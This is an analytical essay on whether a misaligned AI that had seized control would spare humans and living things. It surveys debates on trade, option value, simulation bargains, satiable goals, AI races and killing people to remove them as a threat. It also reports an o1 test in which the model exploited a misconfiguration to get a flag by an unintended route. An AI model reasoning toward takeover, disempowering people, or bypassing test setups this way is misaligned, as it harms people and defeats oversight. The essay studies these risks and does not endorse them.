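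War could still be a bad choice for an AI that might lose. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, fighting destroys a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the original resources from a war, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gives them more. Salib and Goldstein accept that neither argument works for an AI that can defeat people while losing almost nothing and needs nothing from them. The conversion scenario starts with an AI already in control, so their case applies mainly to the period before it takes over.

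Even if trade with humans were profitable for the AI, it would protect only the people whose work the AI wanted. The AI might keep a few million technicians and have no use for other people or for animals such as whales.

### Bees and human workers

Living things can be useful without making deals. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of bees, which people could wipe out but have good reason to protect because bees pollinate plants. It also describes wolves that leave young baboons alone, apparently because the baboons help them find rodents. The wolves aren't much stronger than the baboons, but the bee example shows that both sides can benefit even when one is vastly more powerful.

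People need bees to pollinate crops they eat. An AI doesn't eat, so it would probably need bees only for as long as it needed people. It might need people for some time, because an AI that killed everyone before it could run mines, power stations and chip factories by itself would stop working when its parts wore out. Salib and Goldstein note that people are still far better than machines at handling awkward objects, such as laundry. They don't expect this to last very long, but they think a few jobs could remain difficult for robots, perhaps because training data is scarce or because robots' hands are less sensitive than people's.

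Human institutions might be useful too, as Chakrabarti (2025) argues in an open letter to future AIs, which revises a 2023 letter by James Miller, Olle Häggström and others. He suggests that an AI may want markets to allocate resources, and that if it isn't certain of staying in control, it should respect property rights now so that others will respect its own later. Courts and markets could be very useful to an AI that still had to buy its chips, though one that owned every factory could manage without them.

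While an AI depends on human workers, it loses little by keeping the Earth livable, because it couldn't expand much faster without them. But it also has a strong reason to replace them with robots, which could work in heat and fumes that would kill people and so let it build much faster. Replacing them would remove this reason to keep the Earth livable just as the AI became able to do the most damage.

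### What could an AI learn from living things?

An AI might keep living things to study them. Organisms contain working solutions to many problems in chemistry and engineering, and people are an example of how an intelligent species behaves. Chakrabarti suggests that studying people would help an AI that later met other biological species. He also thinks that human minds might work differently enough from an AI's to complement it, and that among billions of people a few may produce ideas unlike any before them.

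The information wouldn't have to be very valuable. If Christiano is right that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by about a month, anything it learned that saved a month elsewhere would make up for the delay. A slightly better way to make solar cells might be enough.

But the AI could learn most of this from samples. A genome as long as a person's holds about 6 billion bits. At the storage density that Armstrong and Sandberg consider possible, one genome of that length for each of ten million species would fit into about a millionth of a gram of diamond. The AI could also store frozen tissue, seeds and scans of brains, and keep some organisms alive for experiments.

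An AI would also learn less from each extra specimen. The error in an average usually shrinks with the square root of the number of things measured, so measuring 100 times as many oaks makes the average only ten times as precise. An AI studying oaks would have some reason to keep thousands of them, but very little reason to keep billions.

Samples would leave gaps in the AI's knowledge. A genome doesn't record how a forest recovers from a fire, and frozen people don't develop new ideas. The AI might also miss species it hadn't discovered, or fail to measure something that later turned out to matter. A simulation wouldn't fill these gaps unless the AI already understood the forest well enough to build an accurate one. Still, a few reserves and a city or two would fill many of them and take up far less of the Earth than the biosphere does.

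### The value of waiting

Chakrabarti argues that an AI planning to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn a great deal more, so it should preserve what it can't easily replace. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

Suppose an AI would gain 10 units by clearing a forest today but only 9 by clearing it a year from now, because its factory would start late. During that year it would learn whether the forest has some unexpected use. There is a 5% chance that the living forest is worth 100 units and a 95% chance that it is worth nothing.

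| Choice | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 10 | 10 |
| Keep the forest whatever happens | 5% × 100 | 5 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 5% × 100 + 95% × 9 | 13.55 |

Keeping the forest forever is a poor choice because it probably has no use. Waiting a year is better than keeping it forever or clearing it now, since the AI can still clear the forest next year but can't bring it back once it's gone. In this example, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a valuable discovery is more than about 1.1%.

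Now suppose the AI could restore the forest for 20 units. It could clear the forest today and restore it only if the forest proved valuable. Its expected gain would be 10 + 5% × (100 − 20), or 14 units, which is slightly better than waiting. Chakrabarti expects restoring life to take a lot of resources, and asks an AI determined to destroy life to make sure first that it can bring life back. Good records and samples would make restoration easier, so they would also weaken the case for waiting.

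Option value may be the best reason for an indifferent AI to spare the whole biosphere, because the AI would give up so little. If sparing the Earth means forgoing a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a discovery that increases those resources by one part in a million would just make up for the loss. Nobody knows whether the chance is that high. The discovery would have to require a living biosphere, not just the AI's samples and reserves.

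The AI would also have to expect to learn more about the forest by waiting. Otherwise, it would just lose a year's production.

Keeping its options open would be most valuable to an AI early on, when it would know least about living things. But that is also when rapid industry on Earth would bring it the largest gains, which makes option value less reliable as protection.

### Payment or punishment from elsewhere

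People could try to make an attack less worthwhile for the AI. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources the AI wanted if it defeated humanity. The system would have to survive the AI's attempts to disable it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that threats would work against a far more powerful AI, because deterrence requires the two sides to have roughly comparable power.

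An AI might later meet aliens stronger than itself. Chakrabarti suggests that it would look more trustworthy to any aliens it met if it had treated life on Earth well. They might have picked up our radio signals, or be watching already, so the AI couldn't be sure of hiding what it had done. He adds that the probes an AI sends to distant stars could drift from its goals, and that by sparing its creators it might help establish a norm that protects it from its own creations. These are possible benefits, but aliens might care more about whether the AI keeps its promises to powerful partners than about how it treats weak ones. An AI that couldn't control its probes would also be unwise to rely on them to follow its example.

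In the comments on his post, Soares accepts that an AI might plausibly store human brain-states and sell them to aliens who wanted to revive us. The AI would need only the records, so it wouldn't have to keep anyone alive in the meantime. Similarly, a forest would be worth recording only if some alien wanted one.

A stranger argument concerns simulations. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces it to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007 and sets out what he considers its strongest form. Suppose people somewhere succeed in building a superintelligent AI that shares their goals, and later control a large part of the universe. They could then simulate many societies about to build such an AI, and make the simulations realistic enough to fool a young AI inside them.

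The operators would watch any AI that took over one of these simulated worlds. If it spared people and altered its own code so that it could never harm them, the operators would give it ten real planets. It would have to make the change before it became clever enough to tell whether its world was real. If it harmed people or tried to find out first, it would get at most a server to run on.

An AI that takes over the real Earth can't be sure that it isn't in one of these simulations. Suppose that by sparing people, the AI would give up one planet if its world is real and gain ten if its world is simulated. Sparing them is then the better bet if the AI puts the chance of being in such a simulation above one in eleven, or about 9%. This holds even if the AI cares only about what it can do with the planets.

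Matolcsi recognises that ten planets wouldn't be enough, because the AI would also lose time. An AI that could reach 10^21 stars would lose about 17 billion of them if it were delayed by a month. He proposes that the simulators find out how much each AI expects to lose and give it considerably more. He thinks enough people would care about saving their families to provide these rewards, using less than one part in ten million of humanity's future resources. The total would rise with the number of simulated AIs that earned a reward.

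Philosophers and AI researchers call this kind of arrangement acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. In effect, people who succeeded with AI would give something up to save those who failed.

### Soares's objections

Some of Soares's earlier objections to proposals of this kind don't apply to Matolcsi's version. Soares says people with today's technology couldn't fool a superintelligence, but Matolcsi's simulators are people in the far future with superintelligent help. Soares says an AI wouldn't give up half the universe for a smaller reward, but Matolcsi asks for one planet and offers more in return. Soares also expects a well-designed AI to ignore threats. Matolcsi agrees that nobody should threaten to torture it, and proposes a reward instead.

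Soares raises an objection that is harder to answer. A 20% chance of success doesn't mean that people succeed in 20% of the worlds that branch off from ours, because we may just not know whether our situation is hopeless. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, it would happen in only about one world in 4 × 10^22. The successful worlds, with 10^21 stars each, couldn't give even one star for every world that failed. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are nearly that bad. He adds that the stars could come from any civilisation similar to ours, including one whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago.

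Soares also sees no reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to people. They might reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well, or for making something they happened to like. Matolcsi replies that descendants of humanity would be among the most likely to simulate Earth at this point in its history, and that most of them would probably want people to survive. He hopes that an AI will read his post and take it as evidence that such people exist.

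Soares thinks people in a successful world would have better uses for their resources than keeping such a bargain. Matolcsi promises to keep it, but admits that he may no longer feel the need once his own family is safe. One commenter compares this to a child who vows to spend his adult income on comic books. Another points out that AIs could run simulations too. An AI that had won could simulate young AIs that do well by ignoring people, and if AIs usually win, they would have far more resources for this than people would.

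None of this refutes the idea completely. Sparing people would take so few resources that an AI might do it even if it thought a reward fairly unlikely, provided the reward was large enough. But the argument works only if the AI takes the possibility of a reward seriously and acts on it before it can investigate, and Matolcsi himself says it isn't a sure defence.

The reward would also depend on what the simulators wanted to save. Matolcsi would give the AI the full ten planets if it left people alive and free on Earth, and two if it permanently preserved only a small human population. He would give two even to an AI that killed everyone but kept their minds running on computers, if the copies had experiences like ours, so an AI could get the smaller reward without preserving any living things.

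## Which goals and circumstances would change the result?

The calculations so far mostly apply to an AI that always gains from having more resources, doesn't mind waiting and has no rivals. Such an AI has only a tiny reason to destroy living things. An AI with a different goal, less patience or a rival could have no reason or a very strong one.

### Goals that level off

Let R be the share of everything within reach that the AI eventually controls. The value of some goals grows in step with resources, as with a wish for as many paperclips as possible:

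**value = R**

Other goals level off, so that each further gain adds less than the one before. A simple formula for this is

**value = R ÷ (R + h)**

where h is the share that would half satisfy the AI. Suppose h is a millionth. The AI then gets half the possible value from a millionth of the resources, 99% from about a ten-thousandth, and very little from all the rest.

Suppose each AI already has nearly everything and could get another ten-billionth of the total, which is about what it would lose by starting six months late. The paperclip maker would gain a ten-billionth of the most it could achieve, while the AI whose goal levels off would gain a million times less, or 10^-16 of its maximum.

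A very small risk can outweigh a gain like that. Suppose getting the extra resources carries a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing everything, perhaps because a rushed machine fails disastrously. The paperclip maker should still go ahead, because its gain is 100 times the expected loss, but the other AI should not, because its expected loss is 10,000 times the gain. A fixed loss has the same effect if the AI loses something other than resources. For example, an AI might slightly prefer simple plans and count each complication as a loss of a trillionth of its whole goal. The paperclip maker would still collect the extra resources, and the other AI would not.

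This protects living things only if the goal levels off early enough or the AI is patient. If the goal levels off at a millionth of 10^21 stars, that is still 10^15 stars, and an AI that has only the Earth is so far below that level that doubling its resources would almost exactly double the value it achieves. An AI that cares about the next few years will want to expand as urgently as the paperclip maker does, but a patient one can wait, because a short delay makes almost no difference to the value it ends up with.

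A goal can also concern one particular place. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano mentions an AI that cares about turning the Earth itself into a giant data centre. Plentiful resources elsewhere would not protect the Earth from that AI.

### Bargaining with a cautious AI

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs so that extra money and computing power are worth less to them the more they already have, in the hope that they would accept a modest payment instead of gambling on a takeover. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount, and has a 50% chance of taking over, will cooperate only if people offer it more than half the universe. The table extends this example using the formulas above and assumes that a failed takeover leaves the AI with nothing.

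| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Offer needed if value grows in step | Offer needed if value levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Half of everything | A millionth |
| 99% | 99% | A ten-thousandth |
| 99.9999% | Nearly everything | Half |

The advantage of a levelling-off goal largely disappears when the AI is almost sure to win. Forethought accepts this limit and expects the method to work on earlier AIs that might well fail. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) makes the related point that an AI less likely to win a conflict also has less motive to start one. In the conversion scenario, the AI has already won and people have nothing left to offer it.

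### Would an easygoing goal last?

Yudkowsky doubts that easygoing AIs would remain the only kind. In his essay with the Bernard Arnault comparison, published by his research institute, MIRI, he imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. He argues that OpenAI would consider this AI a failure and build another, and that if OpenAI stopped, Meta or some other company would continue.

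He also argues that a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough, might build a maximiser, which always seeks the best possible result. Building one could itself be a good enough plan. Similarly, a very lazy person who could make hard-working genies might find that making them takes the least effort.

Yudkowsky expects training to produce messy goals with perhaps a hundred parts, at least one of which could always be satisfied a little better with more energy. If one such part makes up 1% of an AI's goal and grows in step with resources, while the other 99% levels off, a further ten-billionth of all resources is worth a trillionth of the whole goal. That is 10,000 times as much as if every part levelled off.

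The genie argument shows that a satisficer could build a maximiser, but not that it would, since many other plans would also be good enough. The argument is even weaker against an AI whose goal levels off because, unlike a satisficer, that AI seeks the best result by its own formula. It would have good reason not to build a machine with an unlimited goal that might take its resources.

But an AI with a goal that levels off might still keep expanding to make itself safer, much as Bostrom's AI keeps checking that it has made 32 paperclips. If spending a further ten-billionth of resources on defences cut the chance of disaster by just 10^-15, that would be worth ten times as much to the AI as using those resources directly for its goal.

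In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) questions whether the market favours maximisers so strongly. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If maximisers tend to cause damage, customers have a reason to buy less aggressive systems. She describes "weak pseudo-agents," which make some result more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about. For example, a robot built from many if-then rules might keep a house tidy without considering whether more computing power would help.

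Yudkowsky answers that AI companies advertise cures for cancer and ageing, and an AI that gives up easily won't find them. Hard problems probably do take persistence. But an AI could search very hard for a cure and stop when it found one, so persistence alone doesn't imply a goal that no amount of resources would satisfy.

An AI's goals might not last, whatever they are. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they're right, an easygoing AI could become a greedy one, or the reverse. In an online discussion of *Risk-averse AIs*, a co-author was unsure whether training could make superintelligent AIs reliably cautious in situations very different from their training.

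### Do most goals call for more resources?

Some philosophers think Omohundro and Bostrom exaggerated how many goals would lead an AI to gather resources. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would be useful to him, but he is unlikely to pursue it because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. An AI whose only goal was to bring a customer a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources, or to take the customer apart, because either would delay the delivery.

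Gallow then considers a superintelligent AI with desires drawn at random, so that no outcome is more likely to please it than any other. If it has only two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or a series of decisions, he finds that the AI is more likely to choose plans that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to make choices that leave it more options later. For example, suppose it can take one of five prizes, offered one per day. The first prize has only a one-in-five chance of being its favourite, so it will probably wait.

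None of these tendencies is a desire for resources or survival. An AI that favoured more choices might even play Russian roulette if surviving each round gave it another decision to make. Gallow concludes that the tendencies at best weakly support the idea that catastrophe is the default result.

If we assume that an AI's desires are drawn at random, we can get almost any probability that it would destroy the biosphere, depending on how we divide up its possible plans. Suppose an AI in control of the Earth is equally likely to favour any of 1,000 plans, and 999 of them would wipe out most life. It will almost certainly choose a destructive plan. If we instead divide the one harmless plan into a million slightly different versions, and again treat every plan as equally likely, the AI will almost certainly choose a harmless one.

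*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) raises a similar problem for the best-known theorems about power-seeking, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Turner and colleagues imagine an AI that receives a reward for each situation it is in. If one choice keeps more situations within reach than another, most ways of shuffling the rewards among the situations favour that choice. Being shut down is a single situation that the AI can never leave, so most arrangements of the rewards favour avoiding it.

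Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless situations, such as counting sheep, that the AI can move between but never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either people can make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland, or counting situations is a poor way to predict what an AI will do.

Thorstad also objects that agents usually have more than one goal. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would have a flawed goal, but it wouldn't wipe out humanity. He thinks the known examples of badly flawed goals come mostly from very simple systems, such as an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes but instead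 put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see the dry ones. When he asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

A chatbot's comments on a hypothetical plan are weak evidence of what an AI agent would do with real power. The bank example is more persuasive, but it concerns how likely anyone is to build an indifferent AI. Thorstad's reasons for not robbing the bank don't apply to an AI that the scenario assumes has no scruples.

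### Recent answers to the critics

Tarsney defends part of the idea that an AI with most goals would have reason to seek power, which he defines as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes or to make them more likely. If a new position would let an AI do everything it can do now, with a better chance of achieving whichever outcome it chose, the AI would have reason to move to that position under almost any goal. General-purpose resources such as energy and computing power come close to giving an AI this kind of advantage.

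Most real choices involve trade-offs. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One machine lets the AI rule out any single outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25% and splits the remaining 75% equally among the others. An AI that wants to avoid one outcome and likes all the others should use the first machine to rule that outcome out. An AI that wants only one outcome should use the second, because the first gives it just an 11% chance. Without knowing the AI's goal, we can't say which machine gives it more power.

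Tarsney finds that the theory predicts most when an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal. This helps explain why an AI might take control of the Earth. It does less to explain why the AI would then harvest a forest, because an AI that could already do almost anything would gain very little power from the wood.

*The Veto Variable: Human Override as a Goal-Independent Cost Term* (2026), another reply, treats people's ability to overrule an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal is, so the argument doesn't depend on drawing goals at random. The paper leaves open how large the effect is. Even a large effect would give an AI a reason to stop people from interfering, which is different from a reason to use their atoms.

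### How impatience changes the loss

A patient AI that waits a month loses about one part in 60 billion of the resources it could reach, because a few galaxies move out of range. An impatient AI also values a result less the later it comes. Redwood Research gives impatience as one reason an AI's very slight wish to keep people alive might not save them. In its example, a month's delay reduces the value of the outcome to the AI by much more than one part in a million.

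| How much less a result is worth if it comes a year later | Loss from a month's delay |
|---|---|
| No less, apart from the lost galaxies | 1 part in 60 billion |
| 0.0012% less | 1 part in a million |
| 2% less | 1 part in 600 |
| 50% less | 1 part in 18 |

If an AI discounts the future at 2% a year, which is not especially impatient by human standards, a month's delay is about 100 million times as bad for it as for the patient AI. It would therefore need a much better reason to slow its industry for the sake of living things.

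Extreme impatience could protect them, though. Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to get better at chess. Omohundro's chess robot behaves differently because it wants to win as many games as possible. Building up an industry is worthwhile only if the AI cares enough about what the industry will produce later. If industry doubles every six months, it quadruples in a year, so the AI should keep building unless it values a result next year at less than a quarter of the same result now.

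By this reasoning, the most dangerous AIs are those that look ahead by months or years. Factories take too long to build for an AI that cares only about the next few hours, and an AI that cares equally about every future century loses almost nothing by waiting. Redwood Research adds that impatience usually makes a takeover itself less likely, because an impatient AI cares less about what it could do afterwards and has more reason to accept a deal now.

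### Two AIs in a race

Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason people would die after an AI takeover. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he explains that moving a couple of days faster adds almost nothing to the total resources AIs can get, but can give one AI a much larger share.

Suppose two AIs, A and B, start with equal industries that double every two weeks. An AI that holds back to keep the Earth livable loses a month, or about two doublings, so a rival that doesn't hold back ends up with four times as much industry. If they later divide everything within reach in proportion to their industries, the possible results are:

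| | B holds back | B builds at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50% each, minus about 1 part in 60 billion | A gets 20%, B gets 80% |
| **A builds at full speed** | A gets 80%, B gets 20% | 50% each |

Whatever B does, A gets 30 percentage points more by building at full speed, and the same is true for B. If A held back alone, it would lose most of its share and probably save nothing, since B's factories would heat the same planet. Two AIs that both slightly preferred to preserve living things could therefore still destroy them.

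With faster growth, even a lead of a few days would matter. If industry doubled every day, an AI with a three-day lead would have eight times as much industry as its rival, or 89% of the total. A lone AI that waited three days would lose about one part in 600 billion.

A race would also make wood much more valuable as early fuel. In the earlier example, burning 25 million tonnes of wood gave an AI 50% more solar panels from then on. That would be worth about one part in 17 billion to an AI with no rivals. Against an equal rival that didn't burn any, the extra panels would raise the AI's share from 50% to 60%. If both AIs burned wood, their shares would be equal again and there would be less forest.

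The two AIs could avoid this by agreeing to hold back, provided each could check that the other complied. But their agreement wouldn't necessarily help anyone else. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter suggests that AIs might agree to share the universe, including the gains from taking the biosphere apart, and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another compares them to colonial powers, which fought each other constantly while conquering other peoples.

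Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, and suspects that he and Christiano disagree about how easily a single AI could gain a decisive lead. If one AI did win quickly, the pressure to race would end. If several stayed roughly equal, those that disliked rapid growth might not prevent it. Redwood Research expects a fast expansion as long as some AIs wanted one, unless the AIs coordinated or the others fought to stop it.

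### People as a possible threat

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares expects an AI to kill people so they can't build a rival superintelligence, while Christiano thinks guarding them would take a negligible share of its resources.

Whether guarding people is a small burden depends on when the AI has to do it. Suppose every person needs ten robot guards, each using 100 watts, about as much as a human body. Together the guards would use 8 × 10^12 watts. That is about 40% of the power people use today, but only one part in 15,000 of the power of an industry that released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and two parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output. An AI that had just taken over would find this a heavy burden and might not have the robots. Christiano agrees that weaker AIs might kill many people during a takeover because they had no easier way to make sure people weren't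 a threat.

An AI could remove much of the danger without killing everyone or guarding them. It could seize chip factories and large computers, which are far fewer than people and much harder to hide. That would give it time to build guards, although people might still have computers it had missed.

The guards would also have to succeed for a very long time. To keep the total chance of an escape below one in a billion over the Sun's remaining five billion years, they would have to keep the chance each year below about one in five billion billion. The danger would shrink as the AI spread to other stars, so the requirement is less demanding than that figure suggests.

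An AI whose goal levels off would care more about this danger than about the resources it could gain by killing people. In the earlier example, a ten-billionth of all resources was worth only 10^-16 to it, so a one-in-a-trillion difference in risk would outweigh that gain. It would kill people if that was even slightly safer than guarding them. If killing them risked a war it might lose, or angered another powerful AI, it would leave them alive. Making an AI less greedy therefore doesn't make people safe unless they are also no threat to it.

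### Evidence from existing AI systems

In 2024, OpenAI tested an early version of its o1 model on computer security challenges in which the model had to break into a program and find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted by MIRI, the target program for one challenge failed to start because of a bug. The model scanned the network and found that a setup mistake let it control the system running the test. After failing to repair the program, it started a new copy with a command that printed the flag.

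Yudkowsky treats this as an early sign that training AIs to solve hard problems also makes them tenacious. He compares this tenacity to that of the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without humanlike passion, because that is how it wins. A version that gave away pawns once its win was certain would be possible, but no simpler to build.

The o1 test is evidence that an AI will sometimes get around an obstacle in a way its makers didn't intend, but it provides very little evidence about whether an AI would want a ten-billionth more of the universe. The test had only one flag to find, so an AI that would be satisfied with one flag and an AI that wanted as many as possible could behave identically in it. Yudkowsky himself warns against concluding that easygoing people have no large ambitions, since nobody has ever offered them the universe. AI agents haven't had that offer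 either, so we can't infer large ambitions from a security test.

Researchers have also tried to measure these tendencies directly. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests versions of the open language model OLMo-3 on six kinds of task based on the standard list of convergent goals. Another AI model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers count how many pass 0.5. This measures how a model reasons in writing, not what it would do if it controlled factories. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that showing AIs would resist shutdown to a catastrophic degree would take substantially more evidence than anyone has yet produced. There is even less evidence about what an AI would do if it controlled a whole planet.

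## Would a very small concern for living things be enough to save them?

A patient AI with no rivals would probably lose less than a billionth of its eventual resources by sparing the Earth, so even a very slight concern for living things might be enough to make it do so. Much of the debate about who would survive an AI takeover is therefore about how likely an AI is to have such a concern, and how it would act on it.

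### The break-even rule

Suppose most of an AI's goal grows in step with its resources, but the AI also gives some weight to the survival of living things. We can measure that weight as a share of the value of everything the AI could ever get. The AI then spares living things if

**weight on living things > share of resources lost by sparing them**

An AI that gave living things a weight of one in a million would easily accept a month's delay to save them. It would lose about one part in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies, and it would value living things about 60,000 times as much as the galaxies it lost. At Ord's rate of loss, it would accept a delay of up to 5,000 years.

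| Weight on living things | Equivalent in galaxies, out of 4 billion | Longest delay a patient AI would accept | Longest delay if it discounts the future by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 4,000 | 5,000 years | 26 minutes |
| One in a billion | 4 | 5 years | Under 2 seconds |
| One in a trillion | 1/250 | Just under 2 days | Under 2 thousandths of a second |

Other things besides impatience can outweigh a one-in-a-million concern for living things. In the earlier example of two AIs racing each other, an AI that held back alone gave up 30% of everything, 300,000 times the most that this concern would justify. The AI would also do better to get rid of people if sparing them added more than a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything to a rival they built.

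An AI that stayed in the solar system might not let sunlight reach the Earth either. It would have to leave a gap in its shell of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun, equal to about 14 millionths of the shell's area. That fraction is 14 times the weight the AI gives to living things, so it would close the gap unless other collectors could make up the loss. But it would still be willing to feed everyone on crops grown under lamps, which would use only about two parts in ten trillion of the Sun's power.

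### Why an AI might care a little

In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano puts a trillionth at $100 a year for humanity as a whole, or about a dollar for every 80 million people. He thinks most societies would willingly spend far more than that on many goals, such as preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. An AI would have interacted with the civilisation that made it, and he sees many ways it could come to care slightly about that civilisation. He could accept a 50% chance that it would, but he thinks 10% is too low.

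Christiano gave more of his reasoning in another exchange with Soares. By "kindness", he means using some resources to help whatever weak creatures happen to exist get what they want. He thinks people, the only highly intelligent species we can examine, devote more than a millionth of their resources to this. People weren't bred to be kind, but such a small amount of kindness did so little harm to their chances of survival that natural selection barely acted against it. AI training might leave some kindness in place too, especially since AIs learn by imitating people and their trainers reward them for being considerate.

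*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes a similar case about AIs that learn from human writing. It compares them to people who discover a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't want the octopuses to die out if saving them was safe and took almost no effort.

Christiano found one opposing argument persuasive. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very clever, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness often got in the way, this training would eventually remove it.

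He also argues that a mind with a great many loosely related preferences is more likely to have at least one that is kind. That is true, but each preference would then tend to count for less. If an AI divided its resources equally among a trillion concerns, and living things were one of them, it would accept a delay of less than two days. It would accept a month's delay only if it had no more than about 60 billion equal concerns.

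### Is a little concern easier to create than a lot?

Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of alignment, which means giving an AI the goals its makers intend. The concern would have to last as the AI became more capable and thought about what it wanted. Yudkowsky makes the same argument in *Transcript*, a record of a question-and-answer session with the podcast *Bankless*. He argues that even if a computer ran Windows 11 for only a tiny fraction of the time, and an old, simple operating system for the rest, someone would still have to write all of Windows 11.

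In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that human kindness depends on many details of how people's minds work. A very different mind would fill in those details differently, and the result probably wouldn't look much like kindness to us. Power might also corrupt it in ways that people wouldn't know to guard against.

The software comparison works well if the AI's concern has to be exactly right, because giving a complicated goal a low weight doesn't make it simpler. It is weaker as an argument that an AI would have no concern at all. Nobody designed human kindness, and AIs already learn a great deal about what people want from human writing, but it is uncertain whether an AI would come to want those things itself.

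Yudkowsky thinks an AI would need a reason to spare people, even if it gave up very little by doing so, and he doubts it would care about them by chance. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he imagines Bernard Arnault spending $77 at a time on random things. Arnault would run out of money before buying three billion of them, and he could choose from far more than three billion things, so he would probably never buy any particular one.

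Christiano's best answer to the random purchases is that people would have built the AI, written most of what it first learned from, and given it its early tasks. That makes the AI much more likely to have some preference about people than about an arbitrary object, but it could also be a preference for changing them or getting rid of them.

### Would the AI want people, or something like them?

Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he doesn't count it as survival if the AI builds an improved substitute. People who want to preserve nature might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and with enough power they would change nature a great deal. An AI could similarly "preserve" humanity while changing it a great deal. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes on AI takeover adds that a soft toy can satisfy someone's wish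 for a pet, so an imitation of people that takes few resources might satisfy an AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares develop this objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want." The AI might grant every wish within a fixed energy budget, until somebody wished for everyone to die. It might hold people to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might move everyone into a simulation, where the first people to master the controls could become permanent dictators. They offer these outcomes as examples, not predictions, to show that an AI could care slightly about people in many ways, few of which would turn out well.

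Christiano replied to an earlier version of this argument that ordinary kindness includes noticing when someone hates the help they are being offered. He argued that if people met a weaker species that objected to their plans, most people would try something else. He thinks it is misleading to call this an unusually precise form of caring. Soares wasn't convinced, but said the exchange had made him somewhat more inclined to expect an AI to keep people alive but warp them, rather than kill them.

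Many of these outcomes would be terrible for people, but some would leave them alive. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more convincingly that slight concern wouldn't give people a good future than that it wouldn't keep anyone alive.

### A share of everything, or a fixed price?

Another objection is that an AI that cares slightly about living things might not give up even a small share of its resources for them. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes describes someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. This person buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. Likewise, an AI could like having people around and still prefer to have an extra galaxy.

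Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes in 2025, answered that by slight caring he means being willing to spend between a trillionth and a billionth of one's resources, however large they are. He agreed that an AI might instead value living things at a fixed amount, and that its concern would then be too small to matter, given the size of the universe.

For example, suppose one AI will always give up a billionth of whatever it can get to save life on Earth, while another values life on Earth as much as a million stars. If they could reach only our galaxy, a million stars would be about four millionths of the total, so the second AI would seem far more generous. But if they could reach 10^21 stars, a million stars would be only 10^-15 of the total. The first AI would then wait five years, and the second less than three minutes.

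Another commenter calculates that an AI would give up a very large amount of computing to keep one person alive. Minimal comfort might take 8 tonnes of material. As computing matter, that material could perform 10^39 operations a second, which the commenter equates to 3 billion years of work by all the computers that now exist. An AI that cared only about how much computing got done would never leave that much matter to a person.

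Greenblatt accepts that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up would have no reason to keep people, but he doubts that minds have to work that way. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. He asks whether people would kill aliens, or do something equally bad to them, if the aliens didn't want their planet turned into computing matter. Another participant replies that people might turn the aliens into computer files whether or not they agreed, because the benefits would be so great.

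Nobody in the discussion had strong evidence about which kind of concern an AI would have. The kind would matter less if the benefit the AI got from more resources leveled off, because it would then gain so little from the extra galaxies that even a modest fixed value placed on living things could be enough to save them.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt tried to put probabilities on all of this, assuming that misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that act seriously against their developers' intentions, have already taken effectively all power.

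| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The AIs have at least a small reason to keep people alive | 85% |
| A small reason turns out not to be enough | 20% |
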